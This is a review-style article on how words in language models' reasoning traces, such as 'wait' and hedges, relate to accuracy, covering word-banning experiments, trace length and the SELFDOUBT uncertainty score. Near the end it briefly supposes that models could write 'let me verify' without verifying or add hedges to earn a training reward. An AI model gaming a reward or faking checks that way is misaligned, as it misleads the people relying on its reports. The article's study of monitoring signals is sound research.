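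A rethink "wait" is a sign that the reasoning so far may be wrong or incomplete, and that the next lines deserve attention. A recall "wait" usually introduces a check of an answer the model already favours, so a reader who treats it as doubt would mistake a careful model for an unsure one. The wording alone does not reliably distinguish the two. In Hwang and colleagues' examples, "Wait, but actually" comes before the jump and "Wait, but let me think again" comes after it.

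Even a rethink "wait" does not always improve the model's answer. Hwang and colleagues compared two models trained from the same base model. One had learned from about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and the other, s1.1-32B, had learned from only about 1,000 traces. The s1.1-32B model wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink "waits", but the model trained on more examples was about four times as likely to follow one with a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. It seems that a model can learn to write "wait" from a small number of examples without learning when to use it.

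This method is seriously limited for oversight because finding the jump requires knowing the correct answer, and a trace that ends in a wrong answer may have no jump at all. A monitor could instead check whether the model's provisional answer changes after the "wait". A change from 80 to 75 euros means the model has revised something, but if the answer then stays at 75 through three rounds of checking, the later "waits" are probably confirmations.

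### What happens when models can't write these words?

Measurements like these show which words accompany good reasoning. To find out whether the words contribute to it, researchers have stopped models from writing them. A model computes a score, or *logit*, for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Setting a word's score very low prevents the model from choosing it, while a smaller reduction only makes it less likely.

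The best-known ban on such words is NoWait, from Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They used traces from QwQ-32B to compile a list of 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe", "check" and "again", and banned every variant of them. They tested three models on AIME and the easier AMC competition, with five runs per problem and a limit of 32,768 tokens. Traces became 13 to 31 per cent shorter. QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 91.3 to 95.5 per cent on AMC 2023, fell from 73.3 to 71.3 on AIME 2024 and rose from 66.7 to 68.0 on AIME 2025. The AIME differences are too small to mean much, because each test has only 30 problems, so two percentage points is three of 150 attempts.

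The ban did more harm to some other models than to the three above, which had all been trained with reinforcement learning. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, had its score on one visual test fall from 34.8 to 27.5 per cent, while its traces became 60 per cent shorter.

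Ding and colleagues banned eight words, including "wait", "maybe" and "but", in the 1.5-billion-parameter model described above. The average score on six mathematics tests fell from 41.5 to 40.9, and the traces became about a third shorter. (The paper reports averages of 43.9 and 44.0, which do not match its individual scores.) But responses were cut off at 8,192 tokens, and the model without the ban used more than 7,200 on average on AIME, so many of its attempts must have reached the limit. The ban may have made the model get some problems wrong and helped it solve others by letting it finish within the limit.

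Lotfi and colleagues penalized 50 hesitation words instead of banning them, subtracting between 0.5 and 4 from each word's score. They worked mainly with *quantized* models, which store their numbers at lower precision to save memory. Out of 500 problems, the smallest model found the right answer and then abandoned it on 19 before severe quantization and on 139 after it. The penalty shortened traces by an average of 12 to 23 per cent across six quantized versions of this model, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. In the full-precision versions of the five models they tested, traces became only 5.6 to 10 per cent shorter. Those versions also became more accurate, but the researchers had picked the penalty that gave the best accuracy for each, which exaggerates the benefit.

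A penalty reduces the probability of an unlikely word proportionally much more than that of a likely one. Subtracting 1 from a word's score divides its odds by about 2.7. If "wait" is the only penalised candidate and has a probability of 0.88, it falls to 0.73, so the model will usually still write it. A "wait" at 0.05 falls to 0.02. A mild penalty therefore still lets the model stop and reconsider when it has a strong tendency to.

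Two other experiments found that banning certain words clearly reduced accuracy, though not in every model. When Qian and colleagues banned the words they had found at the information peaks, accuracy on mathematics problems fell substantially, while banning the same number of random words had little effect. Hwang and colleagues banned words that were more common in wrong traces than in right ones. Average accuracy over three tests fell from 81.0 to 77.3 per cent in one model and from 74.7 to 70.1 in QwQ-32B, but rose slightly in s1.1-32B, from 70.2 to 71.2.

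| Experiment | Words | Models | Trace length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Feng and colleagues | 17 reflection words and hedges, banned | Three models trained with reinforcement learning | 13–31% shorter | −2 to +6 points |
| Ding and colleagues | 8 reflection words and hedges, banned | One 1.5-billion-parameter model | About 32% shorter | −0.6 points |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 50 hesitation words, penalised | The same model, quantized in six ways | 12–23% shorter | Same or slightly higher |
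| Hwang and colleagues | Words more common in wrong traces, banned | Three 32-billion-parameter models | Not reported | −4.6 to +1.0 points |
| Qian and colleagues | Words at information peaks, banned | Open reasoning models | Not reported | Substantial fall |

### Why do the results differ?

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the word lists. QwQ-32B performed well under NoWait but lost 4.6 points in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues. The words they linked most strongly to its wrong answers were "Alternatively", "The", "In", "If" and "This". Banning "the" and "if" interferes with ordinary English, and a model that can't write "if" may struggle to set out a case. Qian and colleagues also found words such as "So", "Let", "Since" and "Therefore" at their peaks. Their result shows that a model needs some of its connecting words, but not that it needs "wait".

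Their comparison with random words is also weaker than it looks. Most of the more than 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary would never appear in a solution to a mathematics problem, so banning them changes nothing. In a harder comparison, Lotfi and colleagues penalised 50 tokens that quantization had barely affected, mostly digits and mathematical symbols. This lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points and lengthened traces by up to 41 per cent. Models perform worse when they lose tokens they use constantly, whether or not those tokens express reflection.

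Models also get around bans by using different wording. Qian and colleagues noticed that accuracy sometimes rose as they banned more words, and that a model without "Wait" could write "But wait" instead, because "Wait" at the start of a sentence and "wait" after a space are different tokens. NoWait blocks such variants, but the model can still check its work using other words. In one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B under the ban still discarded a false solution and tested the remaining one in both equations. Without the ban, it derived essentially the same result five times.

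Training history and the token limit explain some of the remaining differences. Models that learned by imitation seem to rely more on the wording they copied, at least on hard problems. When a tight limit cuts many responses short, banning these words can look harmless because it saves tokens.

None of these experiments measured the effect of "maybe" by itself, because the researchers who restricted the word always restricted "wait", "but" or similar words at the same time.

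### Cause or indicator?

These experiments test whether a model would reason worse without a particular word. "Wait" usually seems to make little difference to a large model trained with reinforcement learning, and more difference to a model that learned by imitation. Kou and colleagues found further evidence in a small mathematics model. They first trained it on 512 solutions full of "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it had stopped using the word entirely, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent.

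Adding such words to a model's reasoning has mixed effects. When Qian and colleagues made a model continue past its first answer by appending a word such as "So" or "Hmm", it solved more problems on two of three tests at the same token limit. The benefit may come from the extra reasoning rather than the word that started it. When Lotfi and colleagues made hesitation words more likely throughout the trace, accuracy fell by up to 34 points and traces grew by up to 445 per cent.

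A word can also indicate the model's state without improving the reasoning. The best evidence that "wait" does this is the inserted-error experiment, because the word appeared after the error. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) examined a model's internal state just before the word and found a small set of features that make "wait" more or less likely. Changing some of these features also changed the reasoning that followed, for example by making the model start again, double-check or express uncertainty.

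This suggests that the model's internal state produces both the word and much of what comes after it. Researchers can change that state directly by *steering*, or adjusting the network's internal activity while it writes. In two small models, *ReflCtrl* (2025) reduced the text in reflective steps by 75 to 85 per cent and the other text by 34 to 44 per cent. But it identified reflective steps by their keywords, so its figures can't show whether the models stopped checking their work or only stopped using those words. *Reflection Steering* (2026) tries to separate reflection from the rest of the reasoning more carefully, and shortened traces by 16.9 per cent on average with little loss of performance.

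The two roles are not completely separate, because a model reads its own words as it continues. A "wait" in the trace can influence the next sentence, as the insertion experiment by Ding and colleagues showed. But an indicator can be useful without this influence, and a developer can't tell from accuracy scores whether removing it did any harm. In the algebra example, the model banned from using such words still rejected the false solution, but with no "wait" to mark the place, a reader would have to notice that from the equations.

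## Do hedges in a trace predict wrong answers?

Traces that end in wrong answers tend to contain more hedges. The link is weak in most experiments, and part of it is due to question difficulty, since models both hedge more and make more mistakes on hard questions.

### Hedging rates in two early reasoning models

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. DeepSeek-R1 (released in January 2025) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had one attempt at each of 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard questions from many subjects, and 4,428 from Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems that vary widely in difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 answered 8.6 per cent of the exam questions correctly and Claude 9.2 per cent. On Omni-MATH, they answered 72.5 and 69.1 per cent correctly.

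The researchers calculated each trace's hedging rate from a list of 42 words and phrases, such as "might", "perhaps", "likely" and "it seems that". The median rate was about 10 per cent on Omni-MATH and 20 per cent on the exam. Within each set of questions, traces with higher rates were less often right, but the correlations were small. The strongest was −0.24, which means that about 6 per cent of the variation in correctness (the square of the correlation) went with variation in hedging rate.

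Converting the correlations into approximate AUROCs makes them easier to compare with other signals. If hedging rates followed bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, would be

d = |r| / √(p(1 − p)(1 − r²))

where r is the correlation and p is the model's accuracy. The AUROC would then be Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

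| Model and questions | Correlation | Share of variation | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | −0.24 | 5.8% | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | −0.14 | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Humanity's Last Exam | −0.10 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Humanity's Last Exam | −0.04 | 0.2% | 0.54 |

Real hedging rates won't fit bell curves this neatly, so the last column is only a rough guide. It does suggest that the correlations understate how well hedging predicted wrong answers on the exam. A correlation with a yes-or-no outcome shrinks when nearly all the outcomes are the same, so DeepSeek-R1's −0.10 on the exam reflects about as strong a link as Claude's −0.14 on Omni-MATH. Claude's −0.04 could be chance. Even 0.65 is below the 0.71 that Del and colleagues found for stated confidence in mathematics, although they tested different models.

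### Why "guess" and "stuck" did better

Some individual words were much more informative than the hedging rate. For each word, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues divided the accuracy of the traces containing it by the model's average accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1 on Omni-MATH, the ratio was 0.42 for "guess" and 0.51 for "stuck", compared with 0.78 for "probably" and 0.87 for "could". The model was right about 30 per cent of the time when its trace contained "guess" and 63 per cent of the time when it contained "could". The effect was smaller for Claude, which was right about 55 per cent of the time when its trace contained "guess".

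The standard hedge list probably did worse because many of its words rarely express doubt. It includes approximators such as "nearly" and "mostly", as well as "should" and "would", which are common in confident mathematics ("the total should be even"), but it leaves out "maybe" and "I think". *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) similarly objects to lists that include "but", since the word doesn't mark a revision in "x is positive but less than 1". "Guess" and "stuck" are more specific. A model that writes "I'm stuck" has presumably failed to find a derivation, while one that writes "this could be negative" may just be introducing a case.

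The comparison also favoured "guess" and "stuck", because the researchers chose those words for their link with wrong answers in the same data but drew up the hedge list in advance. Their 25 most harmful words also include "four", "positions" and "combination", which don't express doubt. Such words are common in counting problems, and DeepSeek-R1 solved only 58 per cent of the discrete mathematics problems, compared with 78 per cent of the algebra problems. A word can therefore predict errors just because it is common in a type of problem that the model more often gets wrong.

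Signs of confidence were less useful. Only "so" was associated with above-average accuracy for both models on both sets of questions, and the researchers attributed that to chance. One likely reason confidence words were less useful is that models write words such as "so" and "therefore" whether or not they are right. If a word appears in 95 per cent of traces, the accuracy of those traces can be at most 1.05 times the average, even if every trace without the word is wrong.

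Vanhoyweghen and colleagues turned their findings into a simple rule that marks an answer as wrong if the trace contains any of the five most harmful words ("complexity", "guess", "stuck", "hard" and "involved"). In a test on 517 wrong and 517 right Omni-MATH answers, the rule flagged 317 of the wrong ones and 160 of the right ones. At the models' real accuracy of about 71 per cent, a flag would raise the chance of an error from 29 to 45 per cent, and the absence of a flag would lower it to 19 per cent. That could help someone decide which answers to check first. But on the exam, where the models failed about nine times in ten, 86 per cent of the unflagged answers would still be wrong.

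The rule clearly beat the models' stated confidence, but the comparison was unfair. The researchers used stated confidence to label answers right or wrong by random draw, so an answer with 90 per cent confidence had a 90 per cent chance of being labelled right. Because both models nearly always stated high confidence, this method flagged only 35 of the 517 wrong Omni-MATH answers. Ranking the answers by stated confidence would have been a better test.

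### Explanations from newer models

DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now several generations old. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied newer models, namely GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models read transcripts of mathematics lessons and labelled what the teacher was doing, such as repeating a student's answer or asking for a reason. The researchers compared 30,300 of these labels with the judgements of trained educators. They analysed the short explanation each model gave with its label, not a reasoning trace, so the results may not carry over to traces.

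Explanations of wrong labels contained more tentative words ("might", "could") and more words about thinking ("think", "realize"). Explanations of correct labels contained more causal words ("because", "therefore"), at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12 for wrong labels. Contrastive words such as "but" and "however" showed no significant difference. Causal words are too rare to help much in judging a single label. If each explanation had 20 words, only about one in 28 explanations of correct labels would contain a causal word, compared with one in 42 for wrong labels.

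Word counts can easily mislead, as an example from Ahtisham and colleagues shows. Gemini explained a wrong label by writing that "the measurement might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". Ahtisham and colleagues read "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but Gemini was describing an idea in the student's question. The sentence also contains "because", which is supposed to mark correct labels.

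A classifier that used all the words in the explanations correctly predicted whether a label was right 81 per cent of the time, but it relied on more than hedges. For example, when the label was "restating", "verbatim" suggested that the label was right and "rephrase" suggested that it was wrong. The random split between training and test data could also have put different models' explanations of the same remark in both sets, which would make the task easier. The classifier worked best on GPT-5 and o3 and worst on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so mistakes are easier to detect from some newer models' explanations than from others'.

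### Is trace length a better signal?

A monitor can also ignore the words and measure the trace's length. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) ranked answers by length, treating the shortest trace as the most confident. They tested six open reasoning models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on ten sets of questions. On average, the AUROC score for length was within about three points, out of 100, of the score for the model's stated confidence. For the larger models, adding the two signals after putting them on the same scale gave the best result in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and question set.

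They then counted forking tokens, using the 50 with the highest average entropy in each set of questions. In OpenThinker2-32B, this count had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length and 0.744 for the probability the model assigned to its whole response. Counting only the best single token gave 0.724, and in seven of the ten sets that token was "maybe". These single-token figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of the 50 tokens after seeing the results.

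"Maybe" looks like a much stronger predictor here than hedges did in the study by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, but Devic and colleagues counted occurrences rather than measuring a rate, and longer traces have room for more "maybes". The forking-token count correlated closely with trace length (median correlation above 0.8), and adding length to the count raised its average AUROC only from 0.738 to 0.739. The count is therefore probably in large part a measure of length.

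GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, divides each attempt's contribution by its length, but this division can't explain why length predicts errors. It gives a wrong attempt a smaller penalty per token if the attempt is long, which could train a model to write more when it is wrong. But when Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the division, the average AUROC of length rose by a similar amount, from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with the division and 0.591 without it. Both gains are small, and both results are far below those for the 32-billion-parameter models.

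Length could also predict errors because hard problems take longer. To check, Devic and colleagues used about 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted into difficulty levels. Length still predicted errors better than chance within each level. This suggests that length reflects more than difficulty, but the levels are broad, and problems that GPT-4o rates the same may not be equally hard for another model. The researchers acknowledge that a different measure of difficulty might account for more of the effect.

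Trace length stops predicting wrong answers when a model can hardly solve any of the questions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Omni-MATH fell by 6.2 percentage points for every additional 1,000 words in the trace, but Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found no such pattern on Humanity's Last Exam. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) helps explain why. It compared each trace's length with the average for correct traces on the same question, and found that length mattered mainly on questions the model solved some of the time. The model solved easy questions and failed the hardest ones at almost any trace length.

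### How difficulty can create a false signal

Suppose a model attempts an easy question and a hard one ten times each. Its hedging rate is 10 per cent on every easy attempt and 30 per cent on every hard one, and it gets the easy question right nine times and the hard question right once. This gives 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 81 pairs, the right answer is to the easy question and the wrong one is to the hard question, so the right answer has the lower hedging rate. In one pair, the reverse is true. The other 18 pairs compare attempts at the same question, so they tie. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is a high 0.90, even though the hedging rate cannot distinguish right attempts from wrong ones at either question.

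Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18, and the AUROC is 0.5 within questions and 81/82, or 0.99, between questions. When a model answers each question only once, λ is zero, and the result contains no information about attempts at the same question. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues used this design and acknowledge that their doubt words could simply be more common on harder problems.

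A predictor can score well just by tracking how hard each problem is. Without reading the traces, Bulut used DeepSeek-R1's other attempts at the same problem to predict whether each of 192,315 solutions was correct, and got an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also tested a predictor that examined a smaller model's hidden states after only four tokens. It reached 0.849 across problems but 0.496, no better than guessing, between attempts at the same problem. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a score based on token probabilities fell from 0.801 for pairs from different questions to 0.583 for pairs from the same question. About 99 per cent of the pairs came from different questions, so the weaker result barely affected the overall figure. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar drop.

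Those experiments used internal signals, so they don't prove that hedges would do as badly. Even if hedges only reveal which questions were hard, they can help someone who has a thousand answers to different questions and time to check fifty. But they wouldn't help someone choose between two answers to the same question, and a "maybe" wouldn't show that a particular attempt had gone wrong.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

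Evidence from comparing traces on the same question is weaker and less consistent. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared several models on the same visual puzzles, adjusting for model and trace length. Wrong traces contained 0.43 more hesitation words, such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually", per 1,000 characters than correct ones. On a test of relational reasoning, repetition was a clearer sign of error than hesitation words. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the study compares different models on a puzzle, not one model's right and wrong attempts at it.

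*ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) covered newer models, using 44,662 traces from 12 systems, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Kimi K2.5. Among traces for the same problem, the number of passages beginning with "wait" distinguished right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.55 for trace length. "Wait" did better on the AIME competition, at 0.68, but was close to chance on two other tests. Uses of "wait" for recall may partly explain the weak result, since *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after a model had settled on its answer as before.

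Even the 0.60 may partly reflect differences between models, because Lee and colleagues appear to have pooled traces from different models for each problem. Their classifier could identify which of the 12 models had written a trace 80 per cent of the time. If a weaker model writes "wait" more often, the word will predict errors in the pooled traces even if it doesn't help distinguish that model's wrong attempts from its right ones.

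They also found that the balance between committed and reflective wording was a better predictor of correctness on easy problems than on hard ones. It separated right from wrong traces with an AUROC of 0.76 on problems that more than two-thirds of the models solved, but only 0.48, about chance, on problems that fewer than a third solved. Doubt may be more informative on easy problems because it is less expected there.

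Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) make the cleanest comparison in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models and used another model to label each passage as making progress or reviewing earlier work. They then subtracted each question's average, so that only differences between attempts at the same question remained. For most models, correct traces were shorter and contained a smaller proportion of reviewing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where more reviewing was associated with better answers. Unlike the *ReasonOps* result, these patterns were clearest on the harder mathematics questions.

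| Study | Signal | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanhoyweghen and colleagues | Hedging rate | Different questions | Correlations of −0.04 to −0.24 |
| Ahtisham and colleagues | Tentative words in short explanations | Different classroom remarks, pooled across models | More in wrong answers |
| Devic and colleagues | Length and forking tokens | Different questions, with one check by difficulty level | AUROC of 0.73–0.74 in one model |
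| Wang | Hesitation words | Different models on the same question | 0.43 more per 1,000 characters in wrong traces |
| Lee and colleagues | Number of "waits" | Same question, apparently pooled across models | AUROC of 0.60 |
| Feng and colleagues | Share of text spent reviewing | One model's attempts at the same question | Lower in correct traces for most models |

None of these studies tested whether "maybe" or "probably" distinguishes a model's wrong attempts at a question from its right attempts at the same question. Reviewing is only a rough proxy for hedging, because a model can check its work without expressing doubt.

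Feng and colleagues found that the share of reasoning steps belonging to abandoned attempts was a better predictor. A lower share was associated with correct answers in all ten models. When they deleted the last abandoned attempt from incorrect DeepSeek-R1 traces and let the model continue, it reached the right answer 23.8 per cent of the time, compared with 9.7 per cent when the attempt stayed in. The failed attempts therefore contributed to the errors. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" may predict mistakes mainly because they tend to appear where a model abandons one line of reasoning for another.

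Checking, unlike hedging, can predict a right answer. In 500 traces from five open models, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) found that a large share of exploration predicted wrong answers, while checks near the beginning and end were more common in traces with right answers. A score that counts both "maybe" and "let me verify" as doubt would mix these two signals, so there is good reason to weigh hedges against checks, as *SELFDOUBT* does.

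## How is a count of hedges turned into an uncertainty score?

*SELFDOUBT* turns the hedges and verification phrases in a trace into a single number, which it combines with the model's stated confidence. It needs only one trace per question and no token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't release.

### Building a dictionary for each model

To get seed words, the researchers asked four language models, five times each, to list 50 words that speakers use when they are uncertain and 50 that speakers use when checking an answer they have already given. They kept a word if at least three of the four models each included it in three or more of their five answers. That left 41 hedges and 48 checking words.

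They then used an embedding model, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. They dropped words far from their group's average, such as "hmm" among the checking words, and kept the ten words closest to each average as seeds. The hedging seeds include "possibly", "maybe" and "presumably", and the checking seeds include "check", "recheck" and "prove".

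To adapt the lists to a particular model, the researchers collected 90 of its traces, without needing to know which answers were right. They took every phrase of one to three words that appeared in at least nine traces and calculated

Δ = similarity to the checking seeds − similarity to the hedging seeds

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, phrases with a Δ above 0.09 went into the checking dictionary, and those below −0.08 went into the hedging dictionary. The method discarded the rest. The researchers chose the cutoffs separately for each model by looking at the phrases that each cutoff would include, so the process is not fully automatic.

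### From counts to a score

The central measure is the *hedge-to-verify ratio*:

ratio = hedges / (verification phrases + 1)

Adding one to the number of checks avoids division by zero when a trace contains none. A trace with 4 hedges and 3 checks has a ratio of 4/4, or 1.0. A trace with 6 hedges and 1 check has a ratio of 6/2, or 3.0, which suggests more unresolved doubt.

A high ratio is a bad sign and high stated confidence is a good one, so the method reverses the sign of the ratio before combining them. It also converts both to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies above the average:

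score = z(−ratio) + z(stated confidence)

Suppose the ratio averages 2.0 across the 90 calibration traces, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and stated confidence averages 85 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The negated ratio then averages −2.0. If the model states 90 per cent confidence after each of the traces above, their scores are as follows.

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
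| Hedges and checks | 4 and 3 | 6 and 1 |
| Ratio | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| z(−ratio) | (−1.0 + 2.0) / 1.0 = +1.0 | (−3.0 + 2.0) / 1.0 = −1.0 |
| z(stated confidence) | (90 − 85) / 10 = +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Score | +1.5 | −0.5 |

The sign of the average is easy to get wrong. The pseudocode in the paper stores the average of the plain ratio, here +2.0, and subtracts it from the negated ratio. Following it literally would give the two traces scores of −2.5 and −4.5. Their order would stay the same, but both would fall below zero, the default cutoff for accepting an answer.

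The ratio also corrects for length only when a trace contains checks. Doubling trace A to 8 hedges and 6 checks raises its ratio only from 1.0 to 1.14, but doubling a trace with 4 hedges and no checks raises the ratio from 4 to 8. If a model's traces rarely contain explicit checks, the ratio is close to a plain hedge count.

### Accepting or deferring an answer

*SELFDOUBT* applies a two-stage rule. If a trace contains no hedges, the rule accepts the answer immediately, whatever the stated confidence. Otherwise it computes the score and accepts the answer if the score reaches a threshold, normally zero. It defers the remaining answers, for example to a person. The rule would accept trace A and defer trace B. The first stage is used only for models with at least four unhedged traces in the calibration set, so it was not used for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

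The researchers tested seven models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (questions with up to ten options from many subjects) and Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles). Of 5,455 traces, 1,384 (25.4 per cent) contained no hedges, and 96.1 per cent of those led to right answers. The full rule accepted 70.7 per cent of answers, of which 89.7 per cent were right, compared with 80.5 per cent of all answers. These figures imply that about 58 per cent of the deferred answers were also right, so a reviewer would mostly be checking answers that needed no correction.

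The absence of hedges was much more informative than their presence. Answers after hedged traces were still right about 75 per cent of the time, only slightly below the overall rate.

The first stage would be unsafe for final answers, which often sound confident even when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 per cent of wrong answers contained no hedge, and 40.2 per cent of unhedged answers were wrong. In the *SELFDOUBT* experiment, only about 5 per cent of errors followed an unhedged trace. This gap may partly reflect the different questions used in the two studies, but a trace also gives a model far more room to express doubt.

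### Comparison with semantic entropy

The best-known alternative is *semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. A model answers the same question several times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. The score is the entropy of the groups, using each group's share of the answers as its probability. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) puts two answers in the same group if a second model judges that each implies the other. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes that grouping by option letter is enough for multiple-choice questions.

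*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a very small model chose D with almost complete certainty, although the right answer was B. Asked five times, it answered D, A, B, D and C. D's share is 0.4 and each of the others' is 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 1.92 bits, which indicates uncertainty. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero.

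The *SELFDOUBT* researchers averaged AUROC over all 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Method | Answers needed | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| *SELFDOUBT* | 1 | 0.79 |
| Trace length plus stated confidence | 1 | 0.78 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 1 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence alone | 1 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.74 |
| Trace length alone | 1 | 0.70 |

*SELFDOUBT* beat semantic entropy in 17 of the 21 combinations, a statistically significant result, and used about a tenth of the compute. It beat trace length plus stated confidence, a method from Devic and colleagues, in only 12 of the 21, and that difference was not significant. Counting hedges may therefore add little for someone who already has the trace length and stated confidence.

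Semantic entropy may also be a weak baseline here, because it gives a score of zero whenever all ten answers agree, whether they are right or wrong. This is likely to happen often when a capable model has to pick from a few options. On a second measure, which averages accuracy over every possible share of accepted answers, both methods scored 0.899. The researchers also didn't test the combination that did well for Del and colleagues, which was stated confidence plus the agreement between just two answers.

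Much of the ratio's usefulness seems to come from the unhedged traces. Among hedged traces alone, its AUROC was 0.70, below those of stated confidence (0.72) and semantic entropy (0.73), although the combined score's was still highest at 0.76.

### How solid are the results?

The researchers argue that the 96.1 per cent accuracy for unhedged traces is too low because of faulty grading. One annotator reviewed the 54 unhedged traces marked wrong and blamed 30 on grading or the answer key, such as "false" marked wrong because the key said "False". Another 16 involved ambiguous questions, and the remaining 8 were clear mistakes. Counting only the clear mistakes as errors would raise accuracy to 99.4 per cent, and counting the ambiguous cases as well would make it 98.3 per cent.

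The raw 96.1 per cent is safer to use than the corrected 99.4 per cent. The correction could only raise the figure, because nobody reviewed the 1,330 unhedged traces marked right, some of which may have matched a faulty answer key. Nobody corrected the labels of the hedged traces either, so they have no equivalent figure to compare with the 99.4 per cent. The annotator also counted a case as a clear mistake only after ruling out the other two explanations. This should lower the count of real errors, not inflate it as the researchers say, because doubtful cases go into the excusable categories first.

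The pooled figure also depends on the mix of models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which supplied thought summaries instead of full traces, account for 831 of the 1,384 unhedged traces. Gemini produced only seven unhedged traces, and three of those were marked wrong. Each model answered each question only once, so unhedged traces may be accurate largely because they tend to come from easy questions.

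The researchers chose some of the settings based on the results. They used ten seed words because that number gave the highest average AUROC on the same 21 combinations. When they made all the dictionary cutoffs 50 per cent stricter or looser, the average fell to between 0.76 and 0.77, slightly below the average for trace length plus stated confidence. The ratio on its own was much more sensitive, with a range of 12.6 points.

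Every test question has a short answer with a fixed key. The paper describes them all as multiple choice, but its list of answer formats shows that some Big-Bench Hard puzzles ask for a number, a sorted list of words or a row of brackets. It is unknown whether the method works for essays, software or long tasks.

The method is also untested on models that have learned to hedge less, or to write "let me verify" without verifying anything. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) avoids rewarding expressions of uncertainty in training because a model could earn the reward by adding hedges without reasoning any better. The abstract of *SELFDOUBT* originally called the method "production-ready", but the version listed for ICML 2026 describes it more modestly as a "lightweight trace-level failure diagnostic".

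### What counts as a hedge?

The first stage of the rule is sensitive to small counting errors. If the dictionary lacks a phrase, a trace that expresses doubt may look unhedged and pass without further checks. When the dictionary contained only the seed words, the ratio's AUROC for Claude on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.83 to 0.70, although the combined score barely changed on average across models.

*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) defends a fixed word list on the grounds that models share most of their reflection words. "Wait", "maybe", "check", "but", "hmm" and "alternative" were among the most frequent in all three models it examined. A list of common words may be enough to estimate how much a model reflects, but a test for zero hedges also has to count the rare ones.

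Published lists differ a great deal. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) uses six hedges, including "maybe" and "could". The list by van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, has twelve entries, among them "probably" and all forms of "seem". *Who Flips?* (2026) also includes words of contrast such as "but" and "however". Salimi and colleagues give a language model instructions that cover approximations and limits on frequency, such as "roughly" and "usually". The differences show up even in a short invented passage:

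> I think it's roughly 75, but it could be 80. However, shops usually discount the current price, so it's probably 75.

| Source of the list | Hedges found | Count |
|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* | could | 1 |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | could, probably | 2 |
| *Who Flips?* | but, could be, however | 3 |
| Salimi and colleagues | I think, roughly, could, usually, probably | 5 |

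Hedge counts from two studies are therefore not comparable unless both used the same list.

The count also depends on how words are matched. *Who Flips?* matches its entries even inside longer words. "The distribution is as I thought" would count as two hedges, because "distribution" contains "but" and "thought" contains "though". *SELFDOUBT* avoids this by matching whole words. It also matches the longest phrase first, so it doesn't count the same words twice.

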